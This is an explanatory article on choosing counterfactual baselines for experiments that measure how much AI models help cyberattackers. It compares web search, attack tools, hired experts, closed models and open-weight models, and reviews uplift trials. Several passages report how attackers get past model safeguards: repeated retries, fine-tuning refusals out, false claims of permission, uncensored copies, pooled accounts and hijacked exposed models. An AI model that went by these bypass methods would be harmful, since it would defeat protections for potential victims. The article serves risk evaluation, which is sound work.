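# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in cyber uplift experiments

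## What a counterfactual baseline measures

A cyber uplift experiment measures how much an AI model helps someone attack computer systems, compared with what that person could do without it. Take a simple case. A participant with no security training has a day to break into a test machine that runs an outdated web application. She works with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and by mid-afternoon she has got in and copied out the hidden string that proves it. (Hacking exercises that use this kind of proof go by the name of capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs.)

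Her success alone does not show what the model added. A web search might have turned up a public write-up of the flaw, and a free attack tool might already have had a module for it. She could perhaps have got the same help from a commercial chatbot or from another open-weight model released a year earlier. She may also have been skilled enough to succeed without help. To find out what the model added, the experimenter has to put similar people through the same task under a different condition, and the choice of that condition largely determines what the result means.

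### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

The baseline is the condition without the tested model, against which the experimenter measures the model's effect. In a randomised trial, it is the control arm, a group that attempts the same tasks without that model. This definition doesn't specify what the control arm can use instead, which might be a browser, a hacking toolkit or a different AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a minimum design for studies of harmful uplift, lets control participants use web search, documentation and anything else they would normally have. It also recommends a condition in which the AI system works alone, to catch cases where the person just passes on the model's output.

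Uplift is the change in an attacker's success, speed or cost that access to a model causes, relative to a stated baseline. For a tested model M and a baseline b:

U(b) = Y(M) − Y(b)

Y(M) is the average outcome with the model, and Y(b) is the average outcome under the baseline b. A novice can attack a given machine for the first time only once, so what a participant with the model would have done under b is a counterfactual. Random assignment lets us use the control arm's average to estimate the average of these counterfactual outcomes. When b is web search, the participants with the model should have web search too. Otherwise, the difference between Y(M) and Y(b) combines the gain from the model with the loss of web search.

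The outcome Y usually takes one of three forms.

The most common measure is the success rate, which gives uplift as p(M) − p(b), in percentage points. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 157 participants that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The trial used three attack chains, each a sequence of steps from finding a target to achieving the attacker's aim. On the easiest chain, the estimated increase in completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically experienced participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant.

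Uplift in speed is a ratio of completion times, t(b)/t(M), which becomes a difference after taking logarithms. Among participants in the same trial who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI access than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again without statistical significance. This ratio leaves out everyone who failed. If the model helps weaker participants finish, their slow times lower the average speed of the model arm, and the ratio understates the help.

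The third form is the difference in cost per success, C(b) − C(M), where C is the average spending per attempt divided by the success rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models' costs on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model (one that users reach only through its developer's interface), cost $15.17 per task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a saving of $9.05.

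These measures can give different results. A model may not change the success rate, because most attackers would have got in anyway, but still cut the cost by 90%. If nobody succeeds under the baseline, the ratio of times is undefined and the baseline has no finite cost per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack works) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better defended victims). The success rate on a fixed set of test machines is relevant to efficacy uplift, while time and cost are relevant to volume uplift. Measuring target uplift requires test machines with different levels of defense.

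The meaning of "uplift" varies across the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, AISI used it only for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, when it used the term at all, meant changes between model versions. "Uplift" also suggests improvement, although the difference in the formula can be zero or negative.

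Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology and other available models already allow. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people would use the model to attack, which victims they would choose and how defenders would respond. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, contrast it with absolute risk, the total amount, and consider marginal risk generally easier to measure. A weakness of marginal risk is that its baseline can vary, a problem older safety-critical industries mostly avoid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that those industries check their systems against fixed criteria within a stable baseline, whereas AI developers choose among several baselines, some of which move.

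### Whether AI helps, and whether the release adds anything

Claims about cyber uplift often conflate whether AI helps attackers at all with whether releasing a particular model's weights adds to what they already have.

The RAND trial bears on the first question. Its control participants had no AI, and the other arm used only closed models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Risk modellers often start from the same baseline. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates every parameter of an attack scenario for a world without language models, using historical frequencies and incident reports, and then works out what the models add. The second question requires a comparison with other AI models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss release with models that anyone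 could already use, both closed ones and the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can do little to intervene once the weights are out, so the change relative to existing technology mattered more than in its earlier releases.

The formula shows how far apart the two answers can lie. Subtract the uplift over an earlier open model from the uplift over web search:

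U(search) − U(earlier open model) = Y(earlier open model) − Y(search)

The difference between a model's uplift over web search and its uplift over an earlier model depends only on how much more the earlier model already helped attackers than web search did. The tested model's performance cancels out in the subtraction. The difference grows as earlier models improve, so a new release can show a large uplift over web search and almost none over a model people downloaded last year.

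A model that adds little risk over its baseline can therefore still be unsafe. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used. If each developer compares its model only with the most dangerous one already available, every release can look acceptable while the total risk rises above what anyone would have accepted at the start.

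The opposite mistake is to take a weak result from a trial with no-AI controls as reassurance about an open release. Half of the RAND participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker with a downloaded model can avoid such refusals, so the trial can understate the uplift from an open release.

### What changes when the weights are public

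*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor it. For a cyber experiment, this means that an open and a closed model of equal skill can differ in how useful they are to an attacker.

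Anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals out of it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful training examples is enough, and once a skilled team uploads a stripped copy, people who couldn't have made one can download it. Analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found numerous models that users had already altered for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. Often no alteration is necessary. When AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. So an experiment that leaves an open-weight model's refusals in place may measure the effect of a restriction that a determined attacker would remove or bypass. Closed models differ only in degree, because customers can sometimes weaken their safeguards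 too, through fine-tuning services that the developer sells.

The developer of a closed model handles every request and can refuse it, flag the account or close it. When someone runs an open model on their own machines, the developer receives none of their requests and cannot monitor them. Companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could coordinate some monitoring with them, but this would not cover privately owned clusters. Serving and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues attribute the risk from private use of these models mainly to well-resourced attackers.

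A developer cannot take back a model's weights once copies exist, and a one-day laboratory session will not capture this permanence. If participants do equally well with the new open-weight model and with a closed one, the measured uplift over the closed model is zero, even though a ban can end a user's access to the closed model next month and nothing comparable can end access to the open-weight model. The released model also becomes part of the baseline for every later release.

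### The six-step framework of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk, which they defined relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models or "other relevant reference points". Their method considers existing defences as well as this comparison, and they applied it to one cyber threat, the automated detection of software vulnerabilities.

| Step | What the analyst has to set out | Their entry for automated vulnerability detection |
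|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | The form of misuse, the likely attackers and their resources | Individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers look for software flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | The danger without open models | Attackers already have fuzzers, which feed programs malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free framework with a library of ready-made exploit modules |
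| 3. Existing defences | How society copes with that danger now | Layered security, defenders' own vulnerability scans, bug bounties |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, in view of steps 2 and 3 | No known case of malicious users automating detection with open models |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risks | How defenders could adapt | Language models extend the coverage of fuzzers and help analysts understand malware |
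| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them; the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically |

The fourth step allows more than one reference point. An analyst can compare an open release with the status quo, or with a hypothetical restricted release of the same model through its developer's interface. The second comparison requires assessing how well the interface's safeguards work, since users do get around them. The safeguards may not help much with vulnerability detection anyway, because defenders also look for flaws, and a developer monitoring its closed model cannot easily tell their requests from attackers' requests.

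Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each form of misuse that the literature had linked to open models, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. For cybersecurity, they chose *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* described the creation of malware in broad terms and named no clear attackers. It did not compare open models with similar information on the internet, or with closed models, which an attacker might use after getting around their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a study with such a gap cannot, by itself, show that open models increase the risk, though the gap does not make its analysis wrong. Their rule for selecting studies did not require these comparisons.

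In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, they judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection. Their evidence was thin and included a single fragment of C code in which ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the same buffer overflow, an error that lets data spill into neighbouring memory. The judgement covers finding flaws but not writing malware, which they said needed a separate analysis.

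The models have changed a great deal since then. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the RAND trial's challenges to Claude Code, an agent (a model connected to tools such as a terminal, so it can act over many steps). With closed Claude models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including challenges that almost none of the human participants had solved. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Neither study measured the marginal risk of an open release, because neither had a condition with older tools. But their results make the 2024 verdict a less reliable guide to current models, because that verdict relied on a lack of known misuse and assumed a fairly steady balance between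 attack and defence. It is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Five baselines

The b in the formula can stand for any of five alternatives that an attacker might turn to.

- Web search: the attacker has a browser, public documentation and whatever descriptions of the flaw turn up.
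- Existing attack tools: the attacker uses vulnerability scanners, which check systems for known or common flaws automatically, together with Metasploit and exploit databases, the public collections of attack code for known vulnerabilities.
- A hired skilled attacker: the person who wants the attack pays someone who already knows how to carry it out.
- A closed model: the attacker works through the developer's interface and has to cope with refusals, monitoring and the chance of a ban.
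- An open model already released: the attacker runs weights that were public before the release in question and that no developer can recall.

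## Deciding what the attacker would use instead

To choose among these baselines, the experimenter first has to name the attacker, the stage of the attack and the outcome of interest, and then ask what this attacker would do at that stage if the model did not exist. The answer will be different for a bored teenager than for an intelligence service.

The nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* show how specific the description can be. Each combines an actor, a target and a vector (the sequence of events that leads from the threat to the harm). The actors range from OC1 (hobbyists making amateur attempts) to OC5 (the most capable states, on their top-priority operations). In one scenario, an OC3 group breaks into a small company through a public-facing application and extorts money from it. A matching scenario uses a large company instead, to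 explore whether AI lets the same group attack better-defended victims. The researchers dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

An experiment usually has to be narrower still, because an attacker may need help with one stage and manage the rest alone. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the malicious code or other means of attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (controlling the compromised machines remotely), and actions on objectives, such as stealing files.

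### The best feasible alternative

The best feasible alternative is the most effective option a given attacker could obtain and use if the tested model did not exist. F(a) denotes the options open to attacker a, and b* denotes the one with the highest Y. If the experiment uses another baseline b, the tested model's performance cancels out as before, and the error in the measured uplift is Y(b*) − Y(b).

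A baseline weaker than b* therefore overstates the uplift by the gap between that baseline and b*, and so overstates the marginal risk. A stronger baseline that the attacker cannot obtain understates both in the same way.

Suppose novices break into a test machine in 10% of attempts with web search, 40% with an earlier open model and 50% with the new model, while a hired professional would succeed in 80%. (These figures are invented.) A novice without money can't hire the professional, so his best feasible alternative is the earlier open model, and the new one adds 10 percentage points. A study with web search as the baseline would report a gain of 40 points. A study with the professional as the baseline would report a loss of 30, wrongly implying that the release made this attacker worse off.

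The best option can also depend on which outcome the experiment measures. The professional may have the highest success rate while a free tool has the lowest cost per success, so the experimenter has to choose the outcome before choosing the baseline.

An attacker may be unable to use an option because he lacks the money, skill, contacts or time, or because he fears detection. Lack of skill often limits what he gets out of an option he already has. Metasploit is free, but a novice's success rate with it may be far below an expert's. Lack of time rules out slow options. If most owners will patch a one-day vulnerability (a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched) within three weeks, a contractor who needs two months to write an exploit for it is not an alternative.

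Contacts matter when an attacker has to buy from other criminals or sell to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the criminal group TeamPCP stole cloud credentials through compromised software packages, then profited from the credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. A newcomer may have no such partners.

Developers of closed models charge for use and can ban accounts, but some poor or cautious attackers get around both limits. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reported that the security company Symantec had set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions of an attack agent. The agent looks for models that their owners have left exposed and uses them to plan break-ins. The owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and avoid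 bans. State-linked groups have other methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them, and another pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through relay software. An experimenter therefore needs a specific reason to leave closed models out of F(a).

Haldane's *Open-source AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks* quotes Vitaly Kamluk, a security consultant, who pointed out that malware developers using open models don't have to send their source code to cloud providers that may be watching for abuse. For an attacker who won't accept that exposure, the strongest alternative is likely to be an earlier open model.

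### Information, automation, skill and general assistance

Sorting the five baselines by what they supply makes it easier to see which ones could meet an attacker's needs at a given stage.

Web search and exploit databases supply information. An attacker can use them to learn that a flaw exists and to find code that once exploited it, but someone still has to adapt the code to the target. Scanners and Metasploit automate steps of an attack, mostly for flaws that somebody has already programmed them to handle. Hired people supply skill, including the judgement to try something else when a step fails. Other AI models, closed or open, supply general assistance that overlaps with all of these, since they can explain a flaw, write code and, as agents, run the tools.

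In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group uncovered a criminal operation that planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool on a mass scale. The flaw let an attacker who already had valid login details skip two-factor authentication, because the developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the code. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and fuzzers are good at detecting crashes and dangerous data flows, but they can miss a flaw of this kind because the code looks correct. Language models are better at finding such flaws because they can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code does. A scanner would therefore be a weak baseline at this stage, and the serious alternatives are a skilled code reviewer and another model.

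Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Those features are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that a model found the flaw.

The ranking of alternatives can also change quickly. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published by the Atlantic Council in early 2024, found that language models did not then appear to outperform existing tools at discovering vulnerabilities. A study that relied on that finding today would probably choose the wrong baseline.

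### Substitutes and complements

Two options are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. A model can substitute for Metasploit by writing the exploit itself, or complement it by telling a novice which module to choose and how to configure it.

To find out which, the experimenter needs four groups. All four have web search. One gets nothing else, one also gets Metasploit, one also gets the model, and one gets both. The figures below are again invented.

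| Attacker | Search only | With Metasploit | With the model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert | 40% | 80% | 75% | 85% |

The interaction between the tool and the model is

I = Y(both) − Y(Metasploit) − Y(model) + Y(search only)

For the novice, I is 60 − 15 − 20 + 10 = +35 points, so the two are complements. For the expert, I is 85 − 80 − 75 + 40 = −30 points, so they are substitutes.

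Comparing the model alone with Metasploit alone shows whether the model can replace the tool, and here the novice gains only 5 points. Comparing both together with Metasploit alone shows what the model adds for someone who keeps the tool, and here the novice gains 45 points. As with web search, participants in the model arm of a marginal-risk study should keep every tool they could have had without the model. The replacement comparison is still useful for testing whether attackers can skip a tool they would otherwise have to learn or pay for.

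In recent cases, attackers have combined models with many complementary tools. A suspected China-linked attacker targeted a Japanese technology firm with an agent framework called Hexstrike, which switched on its own between existing reconnaissance tools such as subfinder and httpx, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Other attackers experimented with a Claude Code add-on containing more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases. The attack agent that Symantec captured came with about 74 tool definitions, for jobs such as scanning the internet and dumping exposed databases. Testing the models without these tools would have missed much of what the attackers used the models for.

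A new model and an earlier model of similar ability, on the other hand, are usually substitutes.

### Finding the stages where help matters

A model that speeds up an easy stage may barely change the overall attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Google DeepMind for finding the stages where help would matter. The researchers used records of past incidents and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, to derive seven typical kinds of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

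The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that pose significant hurdles for the attacker. Besides analysing incident data, they asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts based their estimates on a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI tools. A second expert either made a separate estimate or reviewed the first. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

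Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Actions on objectives took 18%, or 11% without SolarWinds, which was an outlier. Installation took 3%.

These shares limit how much a model can save. If a stage takes a share s of the total cost and the model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction r, the total cost falls by s × r. Halving the cost of weaponization would save about 18% of the total, while making installation free would save about 3%. An experiment on installation could therefore show a large uplift that barely changes the total cost of the attack.

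The estimates describe an expert repeating famous attacks, so they fit a state team much better than a novice. A novice's bottleneck is often a step he can't do at all. In the risk models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 10% chance at the fourth, which gives him an overall chance of about 7%. Raising the hard step to 50% increases his overall chance to 36%, while perfecting one of the easy steps increases it only to 8%. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the bottleneck analysis for each kind of attacker.

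Rodriguez and colleagues next tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF challenges covering bottleneck skills, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, such as avoiding detection, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attacks faster and larger in scale, but the model is now far behind the frontier and its scores are of historical interest. The study reported no results for people using conventional tools on the same challenges, so the scores suggest where a model might make attacks easier but don't measure by how much.

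The framework's outcome measures are less dated. They include the time to finish a stage compared with a human using non-AI tools, the success rate, the skill the attacker still needs, and how easily the attacker can repeat the task across many targets.

### What attackers actually use

Attackers don't always use the best option they could obtain, so it helps to check the assumed alternative against what they have been seen to use. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs, collected by Cisco's security group Talos, that attackers had left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers were writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and looking for vulnerabilities. Most got past the models' safeguards without sophisticated tricks, often just by claiming to have permission. One gave up on a censored model and switched to an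 uncensored version, which completed the task.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) noted that the models in these logs were mostly closed. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, took the view that documented criminal activity in general also mostly involves closed models.

This evidence probably understates the use of open models. The Talos logs come from applications that people mainly use with cloud-based models, and developers cannot report misuse of open models on private machines. The reports also focus on attackers who use AI, so they can't show how many attackers still work without it.

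Attackers have used open models in some documented cases. The Russia-linked group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which prompted open models hosted on Hugging Face to write Windows commands for collecting a victim's files (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that cases of malware instructions hidden on blockchains rose from two a day to eleven after the release of powerful Chinese open models in mid-2025. Haldane reported that state-backed groups now account for most of this activity. The timing is consistent with open models contributing to the rise, but the growing involvement of states could also explain part of it.

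In a 2026 experiment, a control arm without any AI would poorly represent what many attackers would do. If the tested open model didn't exist, the attackers in the Talos logs would most likely stick with the closed models they were already using.

### Three attackers

A novice with no budget who wants to exploit a known flaw in a web application can't pay a professional and may know nobody who would help, but he has plenty of time. He can search the web, download a scanner and Metasploit, copy code from an exploit database and use any free AI model. His best feasible alternative is probably the free tools together with the best free model he can reach, because a model can explain the tools.

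The success rate within a fixed time is a suitable measure for an unskilled attacker, though one success may overstate the model's help. Biasini found that unskilled attackers could assemble working malware but had little ability to update or improve it. In a small experiment in June 2023, four people played hacking games with ChatGPT or Google Search. DFRLab found that ChatGPT helped novices produce working code faster, but that they were poorly placed to notice its errors. A second task in which the target changes and the participant must adapt the attack would test whether the help lasts.

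A criminal group that buys services has more choices. To get into a company, it may buy stolen login details and skip exploitation, as in one of the nine risk scenarios. Comparing the model with Metasploit on an exploitation task would then use a weaker baseline than the one the group has. Bought credentials can also complement a model, since the two-factor flaw Google found was useful only to someone who already had a valid login.

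Cost per compromised victim is a suitable measure for this group, and it depends partly on what hired attackers charge. The number of victims matters too. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) described a campaign that ran several AI agents on stolen infrastructure and could compromise thousands of credentials in six hours.

A state team already has skilled staff, money and usually time. It may succeed against most test machines with or without the model being tested, so expert-days per working exploit is a better measure than the success rate. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the state-backed group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploit code. Google's group considered that volume of work impractical without AI. An earlier open model might have handled some of it, so the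 control arm should include one alongside the usual tools. Experimenters can't recruit a state team, so they have to use experienced professionals instead.

The table gives a starting point for each attacker. A pilot study can test whether the alternative in the third column is the strongest one.

| Attacker | Attack stage | Best feasible alternative | Suitable outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
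| Novice with no budget | Exploiting a known flaw | Web search, free attack tools and the best free model | Success rate within a fixed time |
| Novice with no budget | Writing malware | Public code and the best free model | Share of participants whose program works and who can later adapt it |
| Criminal group that buys services | Getting into a company | Bought credentials or access | Cost per compromised victim |
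| Criminal group that buys services | Finding a new flaw | A hired specialist, or a closed model through pooled accounts | Cost per working exploit |
| State team | Reconnaissance | Staff with existing tools and a closed model behind a relay | Targets studied per analyst per week |
| State team | Weaponization | In-house experts with fuzzers and a privately run earlier open model | Expert-days per working exploit |
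| State team | Staying hidden after entry | In-house experts with their own tools | Share of attempts that defenders fail to detect |

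## Comparing with web search

A comparison with web search measures what a model adds for someone who can already look things up. Someone using a search engine still has to know which terms to enter, decide which page applies to her target and adapt what she reads. A model can do much of this for her and answer follow-up questions. If both arms can search the web, everyone can reach the same pages, so the difference between the arms comes mainly from the model's explanation, synthesis and interactive help.

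*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Meta's trial of its open-weight model Llama 3 405B. One participant asked the model what vulnerabilities an HP JetDirect printer has and what port 161 is. The model answered in 37 seconds, covering default passwords and attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices. All of this is on the web, but a searcher would have had to learn that SNMP uses port 161 before looking up how people attack it.

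An agent also runs the commands. Comparing an agent with web search therefore measures execution as well as explanation.

### Specifying what "web search" includes

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues conducted interviews in 2025 with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, some of them in cybersecurity. The control arms the interviewees described ranged from basic internet search to alternative software and even human experts. They also pointed out that people add a language model to the collection of tools they already use, whereas a new drug might replace a single old one. The label "web search" therefore leaves several choices open, each of which can change the measured uplift.

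The most awkward choice is how to handle AI inside the search engine, because web search now exists in several versions. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, a field experiment registered for early 2026, uses a browser extension to assign about 1,500 people to one of three versions of Google: the standard page with AI summaries, the same page with the summaries hidden, or an "AI mode" that makes AI more prominent. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the researchers found that the summaries reduced clicks to publishers' pages, which suggests that some people take the answer from the summary without opening a page.

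A control participant who reads the AI summaries in search results is getting some help from AI. Suppose novices break into a machine in 30% of attempts with plain search, 40% with search that includes summaries, and 50% with the tested model (these figures are invented). The model's uplift over plain search is 20 percentage points, but an experimenter who forgets to turn the summaries off will measure 10.

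Whether the 10 is a mistake depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If she wants to know whether AI helps attackers at all, she should hide the AI summaries in the search results, because they give the control group help from AI. If she wants to know what a particular model adds for an attacker who would otherwise use Google, she should leave them on, because he would see them too. In both cases she should report whether the summaries were on and the date of the experiment, since search companies keep changing their results pages.

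Hiding AI summaries in search results is fairly easy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of novices answering biology questions, had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Removing AI-written content from the pages themselves is much harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that people also use AI to write online content, so a control participant may follow an AI-written tutorial. The standard suggests restricting some search engines or websites, though no block list will catch every such page.

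Control participants can also open a chatbot. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried hard to prevent it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory sessions. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, used firewalls to block AI summaries and every known chatbot for the control arm, and banned participants from studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since some participants may not have admitted to breaking the rules.

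Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. They relied partly on participants having little incentive to cheat, since most of those on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay who earned nothing extra for a right answer. This will be hard to copy in many cyber trials, because a payment for each captured flag motivates people to try hard, as a real attacker would, but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Some interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues recommended an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data.

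Experimenters also need a rule for forums. Hong and colleagues let control participants read sites such as Reddit but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. This keeps live help from other people out of the control arm, although a real attacker could post a question and wait for an answer. Allowing posts would move the baseline partway towards one in which the attacker gets help from someone skilled.

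Published solutions can also distort the comparison. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. CTFs have the same problem, because players often publish walkthroughs of challenges on public platforms. A control participant who finds one can copy the steps, which shrinks the measured uplift. The walkthrough may also be in the model's training data, which would raise the model's score for a reason unrelated to how well it helps with a new target.

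Whether to ban walkthroughs depends on the threat being studied. An attacker who wants to use a one-day vulnerability can often find public instructions for it, so a trial of that threat should let both arms search for them. For a threat that involves unfamiliar systems or new flaws, the experimenter needs unpublished challenges.

The rules also have to cover software. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, uses internet access as a stand-in for all existing public tools. In cybersecurity, many of those tools are programs that participants can download within minutes, so the study also has to specify whether they may install them. Letting the control arm install Metasploit brings in part of the next baseline, while banning all installation leaves out something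 a real novice could have. The rule should be the same in both arms.

### Meta's trial of Llama 3 405B

The first attempts to compare a chatbot with web search on hacking tasks were small. In DFRLab's June 2023 experiment, three of the four participants had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. They played two sets of online games, one on a remote file system and one on a website, in which each level hid the password to the next. The chatbot was ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and its safeguards made it less useful when novices asked for high-level instruction on how to complete a hacking task, though the participants found ways around them. The experiment shows how novices use a chatbot, but it had far too few participants to estimate uplift.

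Meta's trial, published in July 2024, was much larger, with 62 Meta employees who had volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Wan and colleagues call the second group novices, although an engineer at a software company starts with far more technical knowledge than most people with no security training.

Each participant spent an hour on a challenge using search engines such as Google and Bing, but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B through a chat window. The challenges ran on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking exercises. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took. The phases were network reconnaissance, identifying a vulnerability,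 exploiting it and privilege escalation (gaining greater rights on a machine the attacker has already entered).

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases but saved an average of 1 minute and 44 seconds per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed every phase of either challenge, and the phases on which novices seemed to get faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

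The participants' comments fit these figures. Novices reported less mental effort and felt that they learned faster. One experienced participant found the model good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try, and another complained that it slowed the work down by being more helpful than necessary. Since the researchers encouraged everyone to use the model, the 6% drop may partly reflect experts continuing to use a tool they found unhelpful, when they would normally have stopped.

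### The problem of fixed order

Everyone in Meta's trial worked without the model first and with it second. Anything that changed between the two hours is therefore mixed up with the effect of the model. If d is the average difference between the second hour and the first, then

d = U + L + X

where U is the uplift, L is the benefit of having practised for an hour, and X covers every other difference between the hours, such as a slightly harder challenge. The trial measured d and had no way to separate the three terms.

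Wan and colleagues name several possible confounds. Participants may have reused approaches they had just learned, which would make the model look better than it was. Some may have been short of time in the second hour because it ran into their scheduled meetings, and others may have hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. Either would make the model look worse. Because the biases point in opposite directions, the true uplift could be larger or smaller than the measured difference.

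A crossover design deals with most of this by having half the participants use the model first. Leave X aside for a moment and write L₀ for what people learn in an hour without the model and L₁ for what they learn in an hour with it. The difference between working with and without the model is then:

- for people who use the model second: U + L₀
- for people who use the model first: U − L₁

The average of the two is U + (L₀ − L₁)/2. If people learn equally fast in both conditions, the practice effect cancels, leaving U. If they learn faster with the model, L₁ exceeds L₀ and the average understates the uplift, because people carry what they learned with the model into their hour without it. Separate groups avoid this problem but need more participants.

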